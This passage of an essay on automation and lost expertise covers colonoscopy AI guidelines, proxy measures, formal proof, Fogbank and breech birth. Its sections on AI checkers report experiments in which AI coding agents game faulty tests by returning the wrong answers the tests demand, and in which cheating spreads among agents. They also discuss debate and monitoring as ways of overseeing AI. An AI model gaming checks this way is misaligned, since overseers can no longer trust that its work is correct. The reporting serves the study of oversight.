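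### How the guideline panels decided

Expert panels reached different conclusions from this evidence. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a guideline in the medical journal BMJ, advised against routine use of CADe. Its panel, which included patients, clinicians and specialists in research methods, judged that the benefits were small and uncertain, while many patients were likely to face extra colonoscopies.

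The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy used the same trials and simulation but recommended CADe for screening and follow-up. Its panel of colonoscopy experts voted 13 to 6. Bretthauer and colleagues explain that the majority thought most well-informed patients would accept the burden for a possible reduction in cancer. Both recommendations were explicitly weak. In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way because the evidence on cancers and deaths was of very low certainty. It still called the ADR an "important surrogate outcome".

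In March 2026 NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on treatments and technologies, allowed hospitals to use six CADe systems for four years while the companies collect more evidence. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), NICE asks for ADR figures by type and size of polyp, and for the number of cancers that appear after colonoscopy. The cancer figures may show little by 2030, because a precancerous growth usually takes five to ten years to become advanced cancer, according to Zhang and colleagues. Most of the cancers prevented by removing tiny adenomas in 2027 would therefore have appeared after the four years ended.

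The BMJ and European panels disagreed mainly about values. Better outcome data could show how many cancers CADe prevents, but panels would still have to judge how many extra colonoscopies are worth doing to prevent one cancer.

### Who doubted the ADR, and on what grounds

Colonoscopy specialists, as well as experts in research methods, raised the doubts in these documents, and the specialists provided information that the trial figures could not. The clinical experts who advised NICE accepted that doctors with higher ADRs had fewer patients who later developed cancer. But they pointed out that this evidence dated from before AI, when a rise in ADR was likely to reflect better technique. An endoscopist who examines more of the bowel wall finds more growths of every kind, including dangerous ones. CADe marks what is already on the screen without exposing more of the bowel, so the same rise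 in ADR with CADe might prevent fewer cancers.

If Corley and colleagues' figure of 3 per cent fewer cancers per percentage point of ADR applied to CADe, the eight-point rise in the pooled trials would mean about 22 per cent fewer cancers (0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78). If the clinical experts are right, the true reduction could be far smaller. A careless endoscopist could also reach a respectable ADR with CADe while leaving parts of the bowel unseen, and the rate could then no longer be used to identify who needs more training.

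The experts may have overstated their argument, because endoscopists also miss growths that are fully visible on the screen, and CADe could help with those. In six trials that measured missed adenomas, endoscopists overlooked 35 per cent without CADe and 16 per cent with it. Some of these adenomas might have become cancer, although one expert told NICE that fewer than one in 1,000 polyps under 5 millimetres do. The failure of ADR as a proxy under CADe is therefore suspected but not established.

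Shahnaz Sultan, a gastroenterologist who worked on both the BMJ and American guidelines, put the doubt more bluntly. "Right now, AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions," she said in a press release that Patient Care Online (2025) quotes. Her criticism draws on trial results that anyone could read, whereas the argument about technique draws on knowledge of what endoscopists do to achieve a high ADR. The argument about technique is a clear example of judging the measure itself, because it would hold even if every recorded adenoma were real. The experts may have needed years of practice to think of it, but it was not tacit by the time NICE published it, since it can be explained in a paragraph.

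### What still takes expertise

Defenders of expertise can reply that someone still has to gather outcome data, start trials and interpret the results. Before CAST, doctors had treated the extra heartbeats for two decades. The trial took less than two years to show that two of the drugs were harmful, so most of the delay came before anyone ran it. Somebody had to question a widely accepted treatment and persuade others to give half the patients a placebo.

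The CAST investigators also had to choose what to count. Their main outcome was sudden cardiac death. If they had chosen the number of extra beats instead, encainide and flecainide would have looked successful.

Someone then has to read the results carefully. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a paper on how trials can mislead, describes a trial of another heart drug, lorcainide, by Cowley and colleagues. Within six weeks, nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one of the 47 on a placebo. Cowley and colleagues concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmia and said they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

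Their evidence for effectiveness was that in week 6 only two of 24 patients on lorcainide had severe arrhythmia (8 per cent), compared with 13 of 34 on a placebo (38 per cent). But these figures leave out the patients who had died. If each death counts as a failure of treatment, the failures rise to 11 of 33 on lorcainide and 14 of 35 on the placebo, or 33 and 40 per cent, and most of the apparent benefit disappears. The deaths were in the data, but the researchers gave more weight to arrhythmia, the proxy.

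This reply establishes that noticing a failed measure takes judgement, but not that the judgement must come from people who do the work. The most important skills in CAST were designing a trial and comparing death rates, and a statistician can learn both without treating a patient. Practitioners contributed more to the doubts about the ADR, because they knew why the rate had once been informative. An institution that automated its clinical work but kept good trial designers would probably still catch failures like the one in CAST, but it would be more likely to miss a change in what a familiar figure means.

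### Where counting outcomes is enough

Outcome data can replace practitioners' judgement where people agree on the outcome, it occurs often and soon enough to measure, and there is a fair comparison group. Many drug treatments meet these conditions, since few people dispute that fewer deaths are better and researchers can assign the drug at random. Lending nearly meets them. A lender learns within a few years which borrowers have repaid, but rarely learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid unless it approves some of them at random.

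The agreed outcome in cancer screening takes a long time to appear, so hospitals have to rely in the meantime on proxies such as the adenoma detection rate (ADR) and on people who understand how those proxies work. Accidents, the agreed outcome in airline safety, are too rare to be a good guide, as the run of safe flights before Air France 447 showed.

In teaching, the difficulty is agreeing on what to measure. A randomised trial can show which of two methods produces better exam results, and the unaided exam in Turkey showed that practice scores had become misleading. But no trial can establish that an exam measures what education is for. Parents, employers and teachers may want curiosity, useful skills or good citizenship, and they would weigh these differently even with perfect data. Earnings at 40 are easy to measure, but only decades later, and they also depend on family, luck and the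 economy.

Research is harder still. A university can count papers and citations within a few years, but researchers have strong reasons to raise both of these proxies. Waiting 30 years to see which results proved useful would be too slow to guide funding, and it would undervalue work that mainly helped people understand something. Universities therefore ask other researchers to judge whether the work is good. The fourth premise is most plausible here, because without those judgements a university would have little except the proxies to go on. But the judgements are also hardest to check here, since no later count of outcomes can show which experts were right.

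## Noticing failed measures with AI checkers

A university that lost the researchers who judge its work could use AI systems to assess that work and to check whether its measures have failed. If the systems noticed failed measures as well as the researchers had, the fourth premise would be false even where outcome data come too late to help.

### The case for AI checkers

An AI system can read far more than any expert has time for. When British surgeries were holding back appointments to meet the 48-hour target, a program with access to their telephone records could have compared the appointments callers asked for with those receptionists offered, then checked the results against the official figures. Ngo expects this kind of monitoring in an automated economy.

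AI may also do well where experts do badly, such as in noticing a slow decline. A program can compare this year's consultations with a sample from ten years ago without tiring. But it can only use the records the institution kept, so if a surgery never wrote down the bookings it refused, the program could not compare refusals over time.

It is less clear whether AI can tell when a measure no longer serves an unwritten purpose. Some evidence comes from logic bugs in software, where a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. This suggests that models can infer at least some unwritten rules, though programmers leave many clues to their intentions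 in the code.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, came closer to testing whether AI can judge the measure itself. He gave AI agents programming problems that each included one incorrect test. Passing the tests normally stands in for correct code, but here every correct program failed one. He told the agents not to use tricks to pass it, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could report the problem or cheat, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

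Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see that a teammate had cheated and got away with it. Its true rate of cheating in that situation could still be as high as about 4 per cent, but it detected the failed measure very reliably. The case was easy because the problem stated what the code was for, and the agent could work out the right answer and compare it with the test. A hospital's records contain no such statement of what good care is.

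### Critique and debate

AI can also help people judge work they could not have done themselves. In a method called critique, an AI system points out possible flaws in an answer and a person checks whether they are real. Confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. The nurse's colleagues, for example, could use a stethoscope to test her claim that the heart was silent.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either, and each attacks the weakest step in the other's case. The dispute should narrow until the judge only has to settle one small point. The method assumes that false claims are harder to defend than to expose.

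Suppose two AI systems debate whether the 48-hour target has improved care. One cites the share of patients seen within two days. The other replies that practices reach that figure by refusing advance bookings, and the first denies it. The judge can settle this dispute without medical training by ringing ten surgeries and asking for an appointment next week.

In the best-known early experiment, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it. Other early experiments found smaller gains or none, especially when the debaters had no text hidden from the judges.

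Two newer experiments used questions closer to real disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries and tested both people and AI models as judges.

| Judge | Subject | Right before debate | Right after debate |
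|---|---|---|---|
| People | COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People | Discoveries | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Discoveries | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Discoveries | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for people judging discoveries was statistically significant, but they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but chance could easily explain this. Both AI judges' results were close to the usual threshold for significance, so the contrast between them may mean little.

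Both models were more accurate before any debate than people were after a debate, so an institution that only wanted the right answer would do better to ask a model directly. Debate is useful when the institution can't be sure the model is competent or honest, and anyone overseeing the model is in that position.

In the COVID-19 experiment, accuracy among people who started with mainstream beliefs fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent when they heard from a single AI adviser, and rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent when they heard a debate. A hospital that buys one AI checker and reads its explanations is closer to the single-adviser arrangement.

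Debate also seems to get less reliable as the gap in ability widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites results published in 2025 from four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. These experiments mostly used questions with known answers, but whether a target still represents good care is partly a dispute about values, which a debate could set out without settling.

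### Human reviewers who know less than the AI

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, perhaps because a weaker partner cannot tell when to overrule a stronger one. If so, human review could start to make an institution's decisions worse once its staff lost their skills.

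These results are old for the field. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and that many used simple classifiers. The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues' measure of inconsistency, I², was 97.7 per cent, meaning that almost all the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular doctor would do with a particular system in 2026.

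### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof is the clearest case of a machine replacing expert checking. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, with every step spelled out. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that people trust the small kernel and so don't need to trust the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that a language model can produce nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject it.

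Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish, but Lean can check the proof without anyone reading it.

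The same method works for software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

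Checking a proof with the kernel takes no tacit skill, so formal proof is a strong counterexample to the idea that all checking depends on practised judgement. But the kernel only checks that the proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement means what its author intended.

### When the statement is wrong

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example. It defines a statement that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition, because it checks that a definition is well formed, not that the statement it defines is true.

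Nobody could prove that version, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous. If the author had written the condition as *n* = 3 and excluded zero, the statement would be true and the kernel would accept its proof, but the theorem would cover only one case of Fermat's claim.

OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who took checked code as a sign that the main theorem was correct would have relied on a failed measure, even though every line of the code was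 correct.

The statement of a large theorem can itself be too long to check casually. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. The file with the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. By November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thought Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

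*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that there is a different mismatch, between OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and its written proof. If so, the Lean proof can still be valid, but it gives no assurance about the written one. The paper also shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Mathematicians usually resolve such ambiguities by knowing what the author was trying to say, which is the kind of judgement that the first premise describes.

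Software proofs have the same weakness. EconoTimes explains that the proofs for the 123 libraries cover 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one kind of computer, and do not rule out other bugs. A booking program could be proved never to crash and still refuse every advance appointment. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove and how to model it becomes the hard part. Their employer sells verification services, but the examples from mathematics support their argument.

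Mistaken definitions can also spread, because later proofs build on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. All seven specialise in formalisation, so they know its difficulties well but also have a stake in how others do it.

### Shared blind spots

Outside mathematics, an institution might run several AI checkers and hope that one catches what another misses. If each missed 10 per cent of failed measures and their misses were independent, two checkers would both miss only 1 per cent, and ten would all miss about one in ten billion. But if half of each checker's misses came from a blind spot they all share, two checkers would both miss about 5.3 per cent, and adding more would never bring the figure below 5 per cent.

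Such overlap is plausible because developers train their models on much of the same text and often on similar human ratings. An AI system trained on the medical literature of 1985 would probably have learned that suppressing extra heartbeats protects patients. Human experts believed this too, so they would have been no better as checkers. The example suggests that AI checkers would be weakest where a whole profession is wrong, unless someone gives them data on outcomes.

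Vaid has some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. In one of his experiments, an AI reviewer decided whether to accept code written by other agents. Those agents often cheated, and the reviewer was the same model, but it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A model reviewing code can evidently recognise a fault that it commits as a worker. However, the instructions stated the rule that the cheats broke, so the experiment does not test whether models share a blind spot about a problem nobody has mentioned.

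Human approval is also a proxy, so it is not a safe final check either. In a debate, the judge's verdict stands in for the truth, and developers who reward the winner reward whatever persuades judges. Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, which is encouraging, but their debaters could support claims with quotations that the judges knew to be genuine. Judges who cannot check a claim might respond to confidence and fluency instead, and judges who had lost their own skill would have fewer ways to check.

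### Cheating that spreads between agents

Institutions increasingly use AI agents in teams that read one another's work, so a failure in one can affect the rest. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out how. He used one OpenAI model in most experiments, and it cheated in 7 per cent of cases when it worked alone. When agents saw in the team's shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent of them cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

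Telling agents how the system measured success was enough to make many more of them cheat. Only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated, but 30 of 68 did when Vaid added a sentence saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, since the agents began to aim at the tests once they knew the tests decided the result.

After the AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw one in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent when it showed that the system had accepted the cheat.

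Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. But no agent in these networks cheated on a second programming problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat himself. He used a simpler program to flag suspicious code, then relied on AI readers to confirm which agents had cheated.

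Even with a good checker, an institution normally needs someone with authority to replace a failed measure. In these results, the reviewer detected the cheating almost perfectly, but the faulty test stayed in place and the cheats remained visible.

### Who can tell that a checker has failed

One way to test a checker is to plant failures and count how many it finds, much as radiology researchers planted wrong advice to test doctors. A health department could create records for 30 imaginary clinics in which a measure no longer reflected good care. If the checker found all 30 failures, the department could be fairly confident that the checker would miss fewer than 10 per cent of similar ones. But whoever designed the clinics would have to know how measures fail, and the test would not show whether the checker could find kinds of failure the designer had not imagined.

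Lean avoids an endless chain of checkers by relying on a final one, a kernel small enough for people to inspect. Xena acknowledges, however, that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let it accept an invalid proof. There is no comparable kernel for judging good care or good research, where the last check is a person. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

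A few experts may be enough where machines do the routine checking. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores. One person who knew what to ask for could make a lot of progress in checking 13 million lines. But the unchecked definitions in Axiom's proof suggest that experts can lack the time to check a proof even when they would need to read only a few thousand lines.

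The number of experts a health service needs would depend on how quickly they could investigate a warning. Suppose AI checkers flag one measure a month at each of 500 clinics, or 6,000 warnings a year. If each warning takes an expert two days to investigate, the work would occupy 60 people full-time, assuming 200 working days a year. If critique or debate narrowed each warning to a point that an expert could settle in two hours, about eight people could do it.

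Those eight would need to know both the figures and the work, as NICE's clinical experts did when they questioned the adenoma detection rate. A central panel that spent all its time on warnings would get little practice at colonoscopy, and its members might gradually lose that knowledge.

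## Rebuilding lost expertise and keeping it in practice

If the members of such a panel lost touch with colonoscopy, they could presumably practise in a clinic until their skill returned. The argument's fifth premise, that people cannot rebuild expertise in time once they find they need it, is usually false for someone who is only out of practice. It is more plausible for a whole profession, which may have few people left who can teach and too few cases to learn from.

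### Relearning is faster than learning

In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed how long he needed to learn them again. The share of the original time that a person no longer needs is called savings:

savings = (time to learn at first − time to relearn) / time to learn at first

Ebbinghaus found that after a day, he could relearn a list of meaningless syllables in about 34 per cent less time than it had first taken him to learn. After a month, he needed about 21 per cent less. He tested only himself. Meaningless syllables are easy to forget, so a professional returning to familiar work should save much more time.

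People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a test on someone's first day back exaggerates the loss. The students who returned to a flight trainer after four months steered worse at first, but regained their steering skill within two to four sessions. AccComp's accountants had visibly improved about two years after they lost their software.

In 2020, the pandemic kept many airline pilots at home for months. That spring, according to the International Air Transport Association, the rate of unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in too fast, too high or badly lined up, more than doubled. Lack of practice was only one possible cause, since aircraft were also unusually light and controllers, with little traffic to manage, could offer pilots shorter routes to the runway.

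Airlines retrained returning pilots through refresher classes, simulator sessions and flights with a training captain. This typically took days or weeks, while a beginner needs well over a year to qualify for an airline. The returning pilots had to pass the usual checks, so by that standard they regained their proficiency quickly. But pilots can pass these checks while flying less precisely than they once did.

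Only people who once had a skill can relearn it quickly. A radiologist who has always worked with AI markings has no earlier way of searching a scan to return to. An institution can therefore count on quick relearning only while it still employs people who trained before AI was introduced, which in most professions is about 30 years.

### Fogbank

In 2000 the United States began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. The work required a classified material code-named Fogbank, which the country had made in the 1980s. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The factory was also gone, except for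 a pilot plant that could make small quantities for tests.

NNSA saw the danger from the start, so it planned to open a new factory by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and the agency would consider a substitute that was easier to make.

None of this went to plan. The factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years, so people there were also out of practice at building factories. NNSA used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other weapons, and resumed only part of the planned work in 2004. It had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of nuclear tests and partly because NNSA was confident it could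 make Fogbank again. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA identified "we did it before so we can do it again" as an assumption that is often wrong.

In March 2007 NNSA found faults in the final batches. An emergency effort, Code Blue, failed to solve the problem in time, and the agency completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant on standby for a year, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

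NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. It blamed the normal difficulty of starting a complex process from scratch and conceded only that the retirements had made this harder. It also said that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the reply in full.

The cause of the faulty batches fits neither account very well. The old purification process left behind an impurity that a later step depended on. The new process removed more of the impurity and so made a worse product. Nobody had documented that the impurity mattered, apparently because nobody knew. Interviews with the retired staff might not have revealed it, since the old factory had produced good material without anyone understanding exactly why.

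Management accounts for much of the delay in the Fogbank case, although it is often told as a story about forgetting. GAO notes that the factory started late by almost exactly as long as the programme was delayed. The engineers also had an advantage that institutions with a failing measure lack, because they knew what the finished material had to do and could test each batch. They could therefore tell that they had failed and, a year or so later, that they had succeeded.

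### The uninvention of nuclear weapons

Five years before the W76 programme began, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that something similar could happen to the whole craft of weapons design. They challenged the common belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented. Textbook physics would survive disarmament, they argued, but designers also depend on tacit knowledge, which would die with them if they trained no successors. Anyone who later wanted the weapons would then have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

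Mackenzie and Spinardi use historical evidence to show that atomic bombs were hard to copy even when they were new. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts how a spy gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American design in 1945. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project.

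These timings do not isolate the effect of lacking tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build a new industry in a country that the war had devastated, as the two sociologists acknowledge. A country with the materials and the written description but no experienced designers would be a better comparison, but there has never been one.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at two American weapons laboratories. The laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but the designers insisted that human judgement was still necessary. No more than a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the country, and the number was falling fast. The designers had an obvious interest in saying that computers could not replace them. The two sociologists favoured disarmament, which gave them some reason to want the claim to be true.

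They call the uninvention "qualified", partly because they accept that people willing to take short cuts might produce a crude device reasonably quickly. This matters for the fifth premise because it suggests that a rough version of a skill may return long before the refined version does. In a health service, a rough skill might be enough to see that a booking rule annoys patients but not that the meaning of a detection rate has changed.

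### Breech birth after a trial

About 4 per cent of babies near the end of pregnancy are in the breech position, with the head up instead of down. Doctors can deliver them by caesarean section, or a midwife or doctor with special skill can help the mother give birth vaginally. In 2000 the Term Breech Trial, a large international study, favoured planned caesareans, and many countries and professional bodies then recommended against vaginal breech birth, according to *Impact of implementation of a breech clinic in a tertiary hospital*. British hospitals came to use caesareans for more than 96 per cent of babies who stayed in the breech position.

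Critics argued that the trial included unsuitable births and that some of its hospitals lacked expertise. A follow-up found no clear difference in children's development at two years. Professional bodies in Britain, France and Canada later supported vaginal breech birth as an option again. The British body estimates that about 2 in 1,000 babies die in vaginal breech births with skilled attendants, compared with 0.5 in 1,000 after a planned caesarean and 1 in 1,000 in head-first births. A caesarean is therefore somewhat safer for the baby, but it carries risks for the mother and later pregnancies, and some women would choose to avoid it.

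By the time the advice changed, many clinicians who wanted to offer vaginal breech birth could not do so safely. In the studies that *Women's experiences of breech birth decision making* reviews, most of these clinicians said they had lacked the opportunity to gain experience. The safety of a vaginal breech birth depends on the attendant's skill, so the loss of skill made these births more dangerous, which gave hospitals another reason to discourage them.

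It also made the original advice harder to re-examine. Walker, Spillane and colleagues had funding for a pilot randomised trial of specialist breech teams, but hospitals doubted that they could staff them. The researchers first had to find out whether 13 hospitals in England and Wales could provide the care at all (*The feasibility of team care for women seeking to plan a vaginal breech birth*, 2023).

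The researchers defined a proficient attendant as someone who had completed their training, attended at least ten vaginal breech births including some with complications, attended three in the past year, helped to teach, reviewed past births and felt ready to work alone. At first they wanted such a person at 90 per cent of births. Several hospitals replied that this would be difficult or impossible, so the researchers changed the target to having an attendant who had completed the training.

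In the study, 82 women planned a vaginal breech birth between January 2021 and June 2022, and 40 had one. Someone with the training attended 35 of the 40 births, and someone fully proficient attended 27. The proficient attendants followed the protocol more consistently. Four of the 82 babies needed neonatal care, and one of them had a serious adverse outcome. Hospitals with a specialist breech midwife recruited 0.9 women a month, compared with 0.4 elsewhere.

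The rarity of vaginal breech births explains why the hospitals hesitated. These births make up about 0.4 per cent of British births, so a hospital with 5,000 births a year would see about 20. Walker and colleagues suggested teams of ten. If one learner attended each birth, the hospital would need five years to give all ten the required experience. Keeping all ten at three births each a year would then take 30 births, more than the hospital has. Sending two team members to each birth would solve this but double the staff time.

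Progress was faster at a hospital in Frankfurt that had never given up the skill. In *Learning Breech Birth in an Upright Position Is Influenced by Preexisting Experience*, Jennewein, Brüggmann and colleagues (2021) followed seven obstetricians who had each attended at least ten breech births and then managed ten under a senior teacher. In the group's first 140 unsupervised births, six babies had serious problems that the birth might have caused. Doctors who had started with no breech experience had two such cases in 40 births, and those with advanced experience had one in 60. That difference could easily be chance, and with only 40 births, the true rate for the beginners could be as high as about 17 per cent.

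The doctors with a little experience had learned an older method, in which the mother lies on her back, and they turned the mother onto her back in 19 of 40 births. Doctors with no experience did so in 1 of 40. People with partial skill can therefore fall back on old habits, so relearning may not always be easier than learning for the first time.

Jennewein and colleagues conclude that teaching this skill does not take years. That seems right for a specialist in a busy centre with an experienced teacher. A hospital in Belgium also recovered quickly after it introduced a specialist team, with the share of breech babies born vaginally rising from 4.3 to 43.5 per cent. Elsewhere, the option had almost disappeared. *OptiBreech collaborative care versus standard care for women with a breech-presenting fetus* reports the pilot trial that eventually followed the British study. In that trial, 23.5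 per cent of women assigned to a specialist team planned a vaginal breech birth, and none of those assigned to standard care did. The researchers concluded that dividing women equally between the two kinds of care was not the best way to compare planned vaginal births, since there were none in standard care.

### How fast a field of 150 could grow

Breech skills survived in a few hospitals, and each hospital could train only a limited number of people. The same limit applies to the imagined profession that shrank from 1,000 experts to 150. Suppose that in each decade, each remaining expert trains *s* successors and a third of the experts retire, and that the successors can teach in the next decade. The number of experts then changes by a factor of 1 − 1/3 + *s* each decade.

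| Successors each expert trains per decade | Now | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 150 | 250 | 417 | 694 | 1,157 |
| Two | 150 | 400 | 1,067 | | |

If each expert trains one successor per decade, the profession grows from 150 experts back to 1,000 between 30 and 40 years after it starts to rebuild. If each trains two per decade, it takes about 20 years. If each expert trained only one successor in 30 years, the number would stay at 150.

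The longer the profession waits to rebuild, the longer rebuilding takes, because growth depends on how many teachers are left. If it waited until only 15 experts remained, getting back to 1,000 at the slower rate would take about 45 years longer. With no experts left to teach the skill, people would have to rediscover it.

The rate of one or two successors is an assumption, and it may be far too low for some skills. A Frankfurt obstetrician needed only 20 births under guidance, so a good teacher in a busy hospital could train many more than two people a decade. The number of breech births usually limits training more than the number of teachers does. Teaching people to judge a measure may take longer, because a manager might see only a few measures fail in a career. The profession also might not need 1,000 experts again. If 300 were enough, it would reach that number in about 14 years at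 the slower rate.

### AI tutors and the game of Go

An AI tutor could ease the shortage of teachers, because any number of people can use it at once. Some of the best evidence comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and professionals soon began to study with similar programs.

In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the professionals' play had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good. Professionals play matches without computer help, so this was a gain in unaided performance.

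Another study of professional Go, by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, found that play improved most in the opening and among younger players. Memorising a program's usual moves helps most in the opening, so some of the gain may reflect better memory instead of better judgement. But play also improved after the opening, and players who had only memorised moves would struggle as soon as an opponent did something unexpected.

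The Go players had practised since childhood and still had human teachers and strong opponents, so they did not have to rebuild lost expertise. Their experience shows that a superhuman program can make active experts better, which is some evidence against the idea that powerful AI must erode skill. It is weaker evidence about people who start without existing experts to learn from. In Turkey, pupils who used the guided tutor learned no more than those who practised in the ordinary way, so a capable tutor does not guarantee faster learning.

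Go also has a clear winner, and players want to win, so they can safely learn from a program that estimates their chance of winning. A medical AI tutor might instead reward students for a high adenoma detection rate, because that is what its developers could measure. Its students could become very good at finding adenomas without learning to ask whether finding more of them still prevents cancer. AI tutors could therefore help people recover task skill much faster, but they would teach people to judge the measure only if someone who could already judge it chose what they taught.

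### Skills that nobody needs again

Some lost skills are not worth rebuilding. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and senior executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, gives an example in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* He once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they don't need to, because surgeons can now deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

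Chehade's point is a fair objection to any list of endangered skills that treats every loss as harmful. Few people regret that accountants cannot add long columns in their heads. But he is describing one surgeon's impression, and surgeons still sometimes have to perform open surgery in an emergency. He also says that people have to work towards such solutions.

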